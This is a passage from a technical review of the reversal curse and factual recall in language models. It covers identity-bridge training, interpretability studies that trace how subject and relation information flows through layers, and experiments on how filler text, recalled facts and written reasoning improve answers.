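Other remedies never train the model to predict A from B's name for the facts in the test. Ma and colleagues' identity bridge adds sentences with no new facts, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". The small example below shows how such sentences could help. Its table gives the strength of each link from a name in the question to a possible answer, leaving out the relation between them.

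| Name in the question | Answer: Cruise | Answer: Pfeiffer |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 1 (identity) | 1 (training fact) |
| Pfeiffer | x | 1 (identity) |

Training fixes three of the entries and says nothing about x, the reverse link. Ma and colleagues use an earlier result that, in networks like theirs, gradient descent tends towards the weights with the smallest nuclear norm that still fit the data. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and keeping it small favours matrices built from a few simple patterns. For this table it is

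√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|).

The norm is about 2.24 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum, exactly 2, when x is 1. The simplest table that fits the data therefore includes the reverse link. Without the identity sentences, training would determine only the link from Cruise to Pfeiffer, and the norm would be smallest with every other entry at zero.

The actual theorem covers two or more pairs and includes relations. It compares the right answer's score with that of each wrong answer. After forward-only training, all the candidates for A get the same score on a reverse question, but adding the identity sentences gives the right one the highest score. The proof assumes, however, that the vectors for a relation and its inverse, such as "husband" and "wife", are exact opposites. The network therefore starts with the two relations already matched and only has to learn which people they connect.

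The simple identity sentences failed when Ma and colleagues tried them on a pretrained model. When asked for Bob's wife, the model often output "Bob", because it had learned to copy the name in the question. They had more success with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", together with sentences giving the husband's name and stating that Bob's name is Bob. When they repeated the forward fact six times, reverse accuracy reached about 50 per cent.

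This text never trains the model to give Alice's name when given Bob's, so the model does generalise. However, it does train the model to go from "Alice's husband" to Alice, which is close to training the reverse fact if the network represents "Alice's husband" as Bob. The result was also fragile, with accuracy of nearly 100 per cent for names that were single-token numbers but 10 per cent for names of three tokens.

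Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suspect that names are the main obstacle. They first gave each person a single learned vector in place of a written name. They trained a standard transformer on some people's facts in both directions and other people's in one direction only, then tested it on the missing reversals. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, ranged from 0.81 to 0.98.

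When Wang and Sun gave each person a two-token name, accuracy fell to zero. They propose two causes. The network may form one representation of a person when it reads the name and a different one when it is about to produce it, so it does not connect the two. Balesni and colleagues suggested a similar mismatch for the bridge entity in two-hop questions. The other cause is interference between people with similar names. If a and b are the network's vectors for two people, and α and β are the patterns of activity that produce them, one training step changes a by

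−η‖α‖² · ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) · ∂L/∂b,

where L is the loss and the derivatives give the direction in which each vector would raise it. The first term is the change meant for a. The second is a change meant for b, and it grows with the overlap between the two patterns.

To address the mismatch, Wang and Sun trained the network to predict the internal representation of the next person instead of the next token. It could then reverse facts, but it did worse as they added layers or made more people share a name. Replacing part of the network with a memory layer, which keeps people's representations separate, helped a great deal. They argue that reversed text and blank-filling sidestep the problem because the network still doesn't store the two directions as one piece of knowledge. But they admit that their own design relies heavily on human help. They had to know where in the network each person's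 representation would form, and for the memory layer they assumed that names and people match one to one.

Names cannot be the whole explanation. In the symbolic dataset that Coda-Forno and colleagues used, every entity was also a single token and most facts appeared in both directions, yet ordinary next-token training scored close to zero on the missing reversals. Zhu and colleagues got a similar result with 200 pairs. Wang and Sun trained for three million steps and reported the best score from any saved version of the model, so differences in training may matter as much as the absence of names. Still, Wang and Sun's result shows that reading from left to right does not by itself rule out a general ability to reverse facts.

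### One record or two

A model might fail to reverse facts because it doesn't know that "father" and "son" are inverses. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* tests this with small left-to-right models trained on invented families. The training text gave both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A" for some families, but only the first for the test families.

After training on sentences like "A is the father of B", the models correctly answered more than 95 per cent of questions like "Who is the son of A?" in the best settings. These questions need the inverse relation but still go from A to B. Accuracy was far lower on "Who is the father of B?", which uses the same relation as the training sentence but goes from B to A. The gap also appeared with relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse to learn. The models had learned the rule connecting fathers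 and sons, but it did not let them recall a father from his son.

The models could apply the rule when the fact was in the prompt. After training on more than 10,000 families, even a two-layer model could complete "A is the father of B. B is the son of" for most names it had never seen. The study covered only a few relations in templated text and did not test reverse recall in a pretrained model. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the reversal curse comes from a failure to understand the relation.

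If masked training repairs the failure, the model might store the fact once and use it from either end, or it might store it twice. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a shared record by comparing the internal vectors just before the model produced B from A and just before it produced A from B, and found them far apart. They also trained a linear classifier to tell whether the difference between two vectors came from a fact and its reverse or from two separate facts. The classifier failed for Gemma when the other fact was unrelated, and mostly failed for BERT when the other fact was about the same subject. The researchers conclude that both models store the two directions as separate entries.

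The distance between the vectors is weak evidence for this. The model is about to produce B in one case and A in the other, so the vectors would probably differ even if both drew on the same record. The classifier is a better test because it looks for any consistent step from a fact to its reverse, but it could find only a linear one, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiment in which they never hid A is more convincing. If training on the forward direction had created a record that also worked in reverse, removing practice on A should not have reduced reverse accuracy all the way to zero.

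A model with two entries may have learned more than a loose association between two names. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained the repaired models on "femp are more dangerous than glon", then asked what glon are more dangerous than. The models did not answer "femp", which would have been false. They produced the first name from the second only when the relation called for it.

The analysis of masked diffusion models is also consistent with separate entries. The shared weight Y_AB lets the network predict A from B whether B comes before or after the blank, while predicting B from A depends on Y_BA. Even in Ma and colleagues' one-layer network, the two directions occupy different parts of the weight matrix, but training on the identity sentences filled in the reverse part even though no text stated the reverse fact.

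## What tracing recall inside the network shows about order

Even if a network stores the two directions of a fact separately, we still need to know how a question leads it to either one. The network might keep a single record of the fact that any question about it can retrieve, or it might have several ways to retrieve the fact and use one or another depending on how the question is laid out. To find out, researchers trace a prompt through the layers and alter the computation to see what the answer depends on.

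### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

Geva and colleagues used unfinished sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". They studied a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly.

Their main method was to block attention, as Biran and colleagues later did with two-hop questions. They set the match scores between the last position, "by", and certain earlier positions to minus infinity, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They blocked attention in several neighbouring layers at a time to limit how much information could pass through the others.

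Blocking the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the effect peaking in lower layers. Information about the relation therefore reached the last position before information about the subject did.

The researchers examined what the vector at the end of the subject contained by converting it into a list of words. A network uses its final vector to score every word in the vocabulary, and the same calculation on a vector from a lower layer gives a rough list of its highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man", the list from layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Cancelling the output of ten early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88 per cent,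 while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

Geva and colleagues therefore describe recall in three stages:

1. The lower MLPs add many facts about Beats Music to the vector at "Music".
2. Information about "is owned by" moves to the last position.
3. Attention heads use that information to extract "Apple" from the subject's vector.

In GPT-2, at least one attention layer ranked the answer above every other word for 68 per cent of the prompts, compared with 31 per cent for the MLPs at the last position. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention heads weren't just copying that vector's top-ranked word.

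The first stage covers so many facts because the causal mask prevents the vector at "Music" from depending on which fact the prompt later asks for.

### Putting the relation before the subject

The prompt "The owner of Beats Music is" requires the same fact but puts the relation first, so the vector at "Music" can now reflect the word "owner". Geva and colleagues compared prompts that began with the subject to prompts where it came later. In both groups, information about the subject reached the last position in the same range of layers. Blocking this information hurt the prediction more, and across more layers, when the relation came first.

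That difference may have little to do with how the network retrieves facts. In these models, blocking the first position of a prompt considerably lowers the probability of the answer, whatever word is there. When the researchers left the first position unblocked, the relation still reached the last position before the subject, but the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60 to 40 per cent. The main route therefore seems much the same in both layouts. However, the two groups contained different prompts, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the same fact would take the same route in both.

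Causal tracing, another common method, runs the prompt three times. The first run is normal, and the researchers save the network's internal states. In the second, they add random noise to some of the words, which lowers the probability of the right answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one saved state. The effect of that state is

P(answer | noise, one state restored) − P(answer | noise).

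Earlier work mostly added noise to the subject, but *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) added it to the relation. In GPT-2, restoring one layer's output at the last word raised the probability of the answer by 2.2 percentage points on average. Doing the same at any other word, including relation words before the subject, raised it by less than 0.1 points. This suggests that information about the relation collects at the end of the prompt, even when some of it comes from the beginning, though a large effect at the last word is partly unavoidable because the model makes its prediction there.

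### The relation takes effect first

Activation patching can measure when each part of the prompt starts to control the output. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, copied the vector at the last position of one prompt into the last position of another. When the second prompt is about the capital of France, a vector from a prompt about the language of France has transferred the relation if the model answers "French", and a vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan has transferred the entity if the model answers "Tokyo".

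The table shows the first layer at which more than 40 per cent of the patches changed the answer in this way and continued to do so at the next tested layer.

| Model | Number of layers | Relation takes effect | Entity takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The gap spans 10 to 16 layers of the network. Agarwal calls these "tested layers", but the experiment tested only every second layer. With a 50 per cent cut-off, the gap shrinks to between 4 and 10 layers, though the relation still comes first in every model.

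The most convincing test took a vector from a prompt about the language of Japan and inserted it into a prompt about the capital of France. At the best layer for each model, the models answered "French" 79 to 86 per cent of the time, although neither prompt asks for that answer. They answered "Japanese" at most 11 per cent of the time. The vector therefore carried the relation "language of" but little information about Japan.

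*Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Whyte and Xu, 2024) found that the relation took effect before the subject in Mistral 7B even when the prompt named the subject first, as in "Given banana, the color of this fruit is". At the last position, layers 4 to 15 showed an effect of the relation only, while higher layers showed effects of both. So the relation's earlier place in the text of "The capital of France is" may not be why it takes effect first.

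Wang and colleagues then moved the last-position vectors from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about a different attribute of another country. When they moved only the vectors up to a layer between 9 and 17, the model named the second country's capital 88 per cent of the time. When they also moved vectors from higher layers, it named the first country's capital 94 per cent of the time. They also inserted a relation vector into a prompt such as "Given France," that contained only a subject. For most relations, the model then did about as well as with a full prompt.

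These results support part of the second view. The network can use its link from France to Paris whenever it receives a suitable signal for "capital of", even if the prompt has no words for the relation. This fits the earlier experiment, in which the wrong ending stopped a model from naming capitals it had learned. But the prompt supplied the subject in every case.

Agarwal also concludes that the entity's late effect reflects "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge". In the early and middle layers, replacing the vector at "France" with the one at "Japan" changed the answer to "Tokyo" 90 to 100 per cent of the time, while replacing the vector at the last position almost never did. In the late layers the pattern reversed, so the information about the country had reached the last position by then.

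The early result is weaker evidence of knowledge than Agarwal suggests. In the lowest layers, replacing the vector at "France" is almost the same as replacing the word, so the swap would work even if the network had not yet looked up any facts about Japan. The result shows that the network identifies the country early, but not that it has retrieved the capital by then.

### Many small contributions to one answer

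In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) examined the last stage of recall more closely, mainly in the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia. Because layers only add to the running vector, they could estimate how much each attention head or MLP contributed to a word's score. They could also divide a head's contribution by which prompt words it had read.

For "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four kinds of contribution:

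- Subject heads read "Colosseum" and favour words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads read "country of" and favour many countries, largely regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs at the last position also favour many countries.

No single contribution has to identify the answer, as the following invented scores show.

| Source of the score | Italy | Rome | Spain |
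|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If these were the only possible words, the subject alone would give Italy and Rome a probability of 0.47 each. With both sources, Italy's probability would be 0.79.

Some subject heads contribute facts that don't answer the prompt. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one raised the score of "basketball". The network therefore raises the scores of several facts about the subject, whereas the three-stage account might suggest that it retrieves only the one that matches the question. The relation helps determine which fact scores highest.

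This suggests that a model may also fail to recall a stored fact when the question's wording triggers the relation heads only weakly, because the right answer may gain some score but still lose to another word. The study did not test this, because it used only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten. The researchers also have preliminary evidence that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, so the sources may be less separate in those models.

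Chughtai and colleagues suggest that their findings partly explain the reversal curse. Training on "A is B" strengthens the MLPs that add facts when the network processes A and the heads that extract B, but it doesn't strengthen a route that starts at B. This supports the first view, but the researchers never traced a reverse question, and they call their evidence "indirect and suggestive". They also point out that modern models use different vectors for input and output words. This can't be a general explanation, because some models, including GPT-2, use the same vectors for both.

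A network can link two words in both directions. Geva and colleagues listed the strongest links between words in the weights of some of GPT-2's attention heads. For one head in layer 43, the list includes links from Chicago to Illinois and from Illinois to Chicago. These are separate entries, like those in the four-name table used earlier, though the method only approximates what the head does. Training text almost certainly contains this pair in both orders, but that may not be true of a less famous pair.

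None of these studies traced a direct question and its reverse in the same model. The closest comparison comes from the models that Coda-Forno and colleagues repaired with masked training. In Gemma, two facts with the same starting entity had more similar internal vectors than a fact and its reverse. This is consistent with the network organising facts around the entity in the question.

Relation vectors could provide a more direct test. Researchers could train a model on facts about invented film directors, always putting the director's name before the film. They could then take a vector for "directed by" from films whose directors the model can already name, and insert it into a prompt that gives only an invented film. If the model named the director, it must have stored the link from film to director. If many vectors that worked for other films failed here, the link was probably missing.

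### Different paths through the layers

A model may have more than one route to an answer, even for a direct question. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process a subject before the model could answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

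They first froze Merkel's vector after a certain layer and reused it in all the layers above. On average, the model could still answer "German" when they froze the vector at about layer 5 of 32 in Llama, or layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

Next, they tested which earlier layers the network could skip. They ran the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and gave his vectors to the layers they wanted to exclude, so Merkel's vector passed only through the remaining layers. If the model still answered "German", it had not needed the excluded layers. At each step of the search, they skipped as many layers as they could.

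| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, counting the initial word vector | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Facts with a different, usually deeper path | 80% | 83% |
| Average layer where the main path ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average layer where the other path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Most facts needed several layers, so no single layer held the whole fact. Most paths in Qwen were non-contiguous, meaning they skipped layers, but only a third of those in Llama were. For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other also gave the right answer.

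The stages of recall also overlap. When the researchers gave the upper layers only the finished vector for Merkel and kept Gates's vectors in all the layers below, Llama failed on 44.5 per cent of the prompts and Qwen on 56 per cent. On those prompts, the model also needed information from the subject's position at earlier layers, before the vector there was complete.

This result and Agarwal's come from measurements at different positions, which may explain why the subject's vector was ready by about layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B but the entity took effect only at layer 20 in the very similar Llama 3 8B. The network may finish most of its work on the subject early and pass the result to the last position much later. It may also complete the lookup at the last position, in which case the vector at layer 5 would identify Merkel without yet containing "German".

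Hochman and colleagues found no strong differences between prompts that named the subject first and prompts that named the relation first, except in where Llama's paths ended. Few of their prompts began with the subject, so they could have missed an effect.

The deeper paths matter for the third view because two-hop questions failed in small networks when the upper layers lacked the second fact. If middle layers in larger models can often do what lower layers do, they may contain a usable copy of that fact. However, these paths started from the word vector of a name in the prompt, while a second hop has to start from something the network has computed. The researchers also don't know whether the models use the deeper paths without intervention. The depth of these paths depends partly on the method, since they ended three or four layers later when the researchers filled the excluded layers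 with Merkel's own earlier vectors instead of Gates's.

They also used Patchscopes, the method that had revealed the bridge entity in the earlier two-hop experiments, to look for the subject's name in the vectors along each main path. It recovered the full name for only 13 per cent of the Llama prompts and 9 per cent of the Qwen prompts, although the models had answered all of them correctly. A network can apparently use an entity before Patchscopes can be used to identify it. In the two-hop experiments, the network may therefore have already retrieved Lennon even if Patchscopes does not reveal his name when information leaves "Imagine".

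### Right answers without the fact

Hochman and Geva both took their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of unfinished factual sentences. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, inspected the 1,209 of its prompts that GPT-2 completes correctly. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on shortcuts, such as assuming a person with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. They also judged that the model was unlikely to have memorised 365 of the facts, because the subjects were too obscure.

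Saynova and colleagues built separate sets of prompts for recall, shortcuts and guesses, and causal tracing gave different results for each. Recall depended on MLPs in the middle layers, as earlier work had found, while shortcuts and guesses depended more on late MLPs at the last position. The main evidence for a lookup at the subject therefore still holds, but averages over CounterFact mix different processes. Some of the alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found could be shortcuts too. A network might get "German" from Angela Merkel's name by one path and from stored facts about her by another.

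Five of Agarwal's eight prompt types test knowledge of words, such as past tenses, plurals and opposites, so much of the evidence for the gap doesn't come from facts about entities. Most of the models in these studies have no more than 8 billion parameters, and the prompts are short sentences with one-word answers. A model might recall facts by a different route when it answers an ordinary question in a long conversation.

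### Two hops in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic have traced recall in a larger model. They used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed in *Circuit Tracing*. It replaces a model's MLPs with a more readable approximation made of features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts such as "Texas". An attribution graph shows how these features affect one another and the output on a particular prompt.

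In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a shortcut that did not rely on both steps.

The researchers checked the graph by intervening in the original model. When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the features for Dallas, it named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the features for producing a capital, it no longer answered with a capital. These separate effects resemble the separate contributions of subject and relation in Pythia.

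Replacing Texas with California gives strong evidence that the model does a second lookup internally. Like newer models' two-hop test scores, this counts against a simple version of the third view, in which the model always runs out of layers after one lookup. But US states and their capitals are familiar facts, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a rare fact as the second hop. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

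The method takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head reads one position and not another. This limits what it can show about order, because the layout of a question could change which positions a head reads. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to include explanations of attention patterns. Comparing the extended graphs for the same fact asked in both directions could show where the computation for a failed reverse question diverges from that for a successful direct one.

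Comparing many facts this way would take a lot of manual work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates part of that work by grouping related features, and tests the method on 15 existing graphs and a simple two-hop task about capitals. But the grouping ignores each feature's layer and position, so researchers would have to add that information back to study the order of recall.

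## What writing before answering adds: extra computation, cues or inference

All three views predict that a model will answer better if it writes before answering. Writing may let the model approach a fact from the direction it learned, reach a stored fact that the question alone didn't retrieve, or feed a bridge entity back in at the bottom layer. Better answers after written reasoning don't favour any one view, so to choose between them we need to know what the writing adds. There are four main candidates.

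| What writing may add | How it would help | What we should then see |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Each extra token gives the network another position to work in | Meaningless text of the same length helps about as much |
| Cues | Related facts make the wanted fact easier to produce, an effect called factual priming | A bare list of those facts helps more than meaningless text does |
| Inference | The model works out the answer from other facts | Questions that need several steps gain most |
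| Varied guesses | Different reasoning leads to different answers, so one of several attempts is more likely to be right | The model is right at least once on more questions, but no more consistently |

### Switching reasoning on and off

Gekhman and colleagues used models whose written reasoning can be turned on or off with an instruction or control token. The weights are the same in both modes, so a difference in accuracy can't come from a difference in stored facts. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and the open model Qwen3-32B on two sets of 1,000 questions. SimpleQA-Verified contains varied, difficult factual questions. The other set, from EntityQuestions, uses four templates, such as "Who is the author of [X]?", with so many possible answers that a lucky guess is unlikely.

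They sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n samples are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. For a model that is right in 2 of 100 samples, pass@1 is 0.02, pass@10 is about 0.19 and pass@50 is about 0.75. So pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at a high k shows whether the model can produce the answer at all.

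Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both datasets, and the gap often widened as k grew. In some cases the score nearly doubled, as with Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Earlier studies of mathematics and code usually found that training a model to reason helped at small k but not at large k, which suggests that the training mainly raised the probability of answers the model could already reach. For factual recall, Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning produces answers the model effectively could not reach without it.

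To compare models, they combined the results into one score:

Ω = Σ k · (on_k − off_k) / off_k ÷ Σ k

Here on_k and off_k are pass@k with and without reasoning, and both sums run from k = 1 to 100. Larger values of k get more weight, so those above 70 contribute about half the score. By this measure, less capable models gained more from reasoning, and gains were larger on SimpleQA-Verified, where the models did worse without reasoning.

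A high k is also where varied guessing would help most, so these results can't rule it out.

### Text with no information in it

To test the effect of computation alone, the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. The model then answered with this text in its context. Its accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions.

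The model might do better in reasoning mode only because its training included more examples of that mode. To check this, the researchers also tried "Let me think." once instead of repeating it. The repeated version consistently did better, although the mode and the words were the same, so the extra length must have helped.

On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of dummy text peaked near 2,048 tokens and declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No amount of dummy text fully matched real reasoning.

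Dummy text accounts for an estimated 77 per cent of the single-answer gain on SimpleQA-Verified and 87 per cent on EntityQuestions, if we ignore that the published figures don't all cover the same questions. The accuracies with real reasoning, 27.9 and 56.9 per cent respectively, come from a separate analysis that left out 25 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 39 from EntityQuestions. The table shows how much the omitted questions could change these estimates.

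| | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Dummy text | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Real reasoning, if it fails on every missing question | 27.2% | 54.7% |
| Real reasoning, if it succeeds on every missing question | 29.7% | 58.6% |
| Share of the gain that dummy text reproduces | 62–85% | 75% or more |

For this model, meaningless text produces most of the gain that reasoning brings to a single answer. Some of that gain may come from switching to reasoning mode, so extra computation probably accounts for a smaller share. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the gains from reasoning to recalled facts, but they base this on pass@k over many samples. Extra computation could matter more for a single answer, and recalled facts more for reaching answers the model rarely gives.

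One example question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with it. Its reasoning contained only a restatement of the question and a plan to search the web. The long dummy text also led to 2018, while the short one led to a wrong answer. A single question with two neighbouring years is weak evidence, but it illustrates how reasoning can help even when its content is irrelevant to the answer.

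### How models came to use filler

Filler is meaningless text written before the answer. It gives the network more positions to work in but no more layers, so it can help only with steps that the network can perform in parallel.

Early models generally could not use the extra computation from filler text. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites two 2023 studies in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler on common tests. Allen-Zhu and Li padded answers with dots in their experiments on small models and noticed no difference.

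Pfau and colleagues showed that a transformer can learn to use filler, such as a row of dots. They trained a four-layer network to tell whether any three items in a list add up to zero in each digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three items do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in zero. With twelve items of three digits each, the network scored 66 per cent when it had to answer at once, which is close to chance, and 100 per cent when dots came before the answer. At each dot, the network could add one pair of items in one layer and look for a matching third item in the next.

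The networks needed specific training to learn to use the dots. In half of the examples, a written list of the pair sums replaced the dots, and the network could calculate these sums in any order. On lists of 14 items, networks trained only on dots stayed at about 71 per cent, no better than answering at once. When each step of the written solutions depended on an earlier one, eight of nine networks failed to learn to use the dots. Because the steps in written reasoning usually depend on each other in this way, Pfau and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

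Later models benefited from filler tokens without any known training to use them. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, required models to answer mathematics problems immediately. Adding the numbers 1 to 300 after the problem raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on 907 competition problems from 45 to 51 per cent, and 300 words of lorem ipsum worked equally well. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024. Results on generated arithmetic problems varied widely between models.

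| Model | Problem once | Problem, then counting to 100 | Problem ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |

Counting made Gemini 3 Pro much worse at arithmetic, although similar filler had improved its two-hop recall. The reason is unclear, but a test with only one kind of filler could miss a model's ability to use extra positions. Greenblatt also warns that filler might help only with arithmetic. The "Let me think." experiment is evidence against that, because most of its questions required only recall.

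### Supplying only the recalled facts

When Gekhman and colleagues read Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning, they rarely found a logical derivation. The reasoning mostly listed possible answers, recalled related facts or described a search. To find out whether the facts helped, they had a model extract them and remove any that only repeated the question. They then removed statements that gave away either the correct answer or the answer given after the reasoning. Facts that mentioned an answer in some other connection could stay.

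They gave the remaining list of facts to Gemini-2.5-Flash in two ways: as extra context with reasoning off, and in place of its reasoning with reasoning on. For comparison, they used meaningless text of similar length. In both set-ups, the model did considerably better with the facts than with the meaningless text. Even with reasoning off, a short list recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with the list worked as well as full reasoning and used far fewer tokens.

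The model may have picked a name it saw in the list, but this probably explains only some of the benefit. When the researchers used a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer, scores fell but remained well above those for meaningless text.

The main example is the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" The model's answer depended on the text that came before it.

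| Text before the answer | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Jitari Malla (wrong) |
| Full reasoning, which lists all ten kings | Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev (right) |
| The extracted facts, without the one naming the tenth king | Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev (right) |
| Meaningless text of similar length | Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king (wrong) |

Gekhman and colleagues call this a classic case of factual priming. It also shows how order can matter, because training texts probably list the kings in order of their reigns. A model that has just read the first nine names can continue with the tenth, but a model asked directly for the tenth has no list to continue. GPT-4 recited Bible verses in much the same way, by turning an awkward request into one that followed the order of the text.

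But writing the list also helps the model count. Without it, the model has to recall the kings and keep track of their positions internally. Once it has written nine names, it needs only the next one, so the example involves a little inference as well as a cue. A clearer case of priming would be a fact that made the answer more likely without leading to it, such as the name of another book by the author in question. The overall results don't separate these two kinds of help. The model also produces these facts itself, and false ones make a wrong answer more likely.

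### Working the answer out

If reasoning helped mainly through inference, it should help most on questions that need several steps. SimpleQA-Verified labels such questions, and Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on them than on simple ones. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, it was unclear whether reasoning helped on the multi-step questions at all. But about nine in ten questions were single-hop, which left too few multi-step ones for a precise comparison.

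Inference clearly matters when the answer is not a stored fact. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this in *Knowledge Manipulation*, the study that included their reversal experiments. They started with a model that could give almost everyone's birth date and university subject, then trained it on questions such as "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?" They also gave each of 100 subjects a made-up "luckiness" score and asked which of two people had studied the luckier subject and by how much. The model either answered at once or first wrote down the facts it needed, such as "October".

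| Task | People in the training questions | Guessing | Answer at once | Write the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd birth month | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Even or odd birth month | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Luckier subject | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| Difference in luckiness | 50,000 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

With enough examples, the model learned to sort twelve months into even and odd without writing anything before its answer. Larger models did little better than chance at comparing 100 subjects this way, even after 2.5 million training examples. Practice at writing the facts first hardly improved the answers the model gave without writing them.

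When the model could write before answering, its success depended on recalling the right fact. In one test, it wrote the correct month 91.0 per cent of the time. If it always answered correctly after writing the correct month, and half the time after writing a wrong one, it would score 91.0 + 9.0 × 0.5 = 95.5 per cent. Its actual score was 94.2 per cent.

Allen-Zhu and Li point out that GPT-4 could correctly judge whether the sum of two small numbers was even without writing the sum, so one silent step was not too hard for it. It had difficulty when the values had to come from its weights. GPT-4 could give 99 per cent of the birth dates in a set of celebrities, but when it compared two people born between 1900 and 1910 without writing the dates, it was right only 52.3 per cent of the time. The two-hop tests showed that newer models combine facts silently much better.

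This fits the third view, because a written month or subject re-enters the network at the bottom layer. It does not explain why reasoning helps with a question like the year of Pennington's award, which doesn't require combining facts.

*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) looks for a corresponding change inside the network. For each fact, the researchers found the MLP neurons that contributed most to answering a direct question correctly. They then measured those neurons' activity on two-hop questions such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?", using only questions for which the model knew both facts. The table shows the change in activity compared with a direct question about the same fact.

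| Condition | Mistral 7B, first fact | Mistral 7B, second fact | Llama 3 8B, first fact | Llama 3 8B, second fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | −10.8% | −11.8% | −10.8% | −9.0% |
| Written reasoning, no examples | +11.6% | −8.5% | +11.2% | +6.2% |
| Written reasoning, with worked examples | +17.4% | +2.4% | +13.0% | +7.3% |

The researchers also changed the neurons' activity directly, without written reasoning. In Llama 3 8B, amplifying the neurons for both facts corrected 38 per cent of the wrong answers, while amplifying randomly chosen neurons corrected about 1 per cent. Switching off the neurons for both facts made 92 per cent of the right answers wrong, compared with 4 per cent for random neurons.

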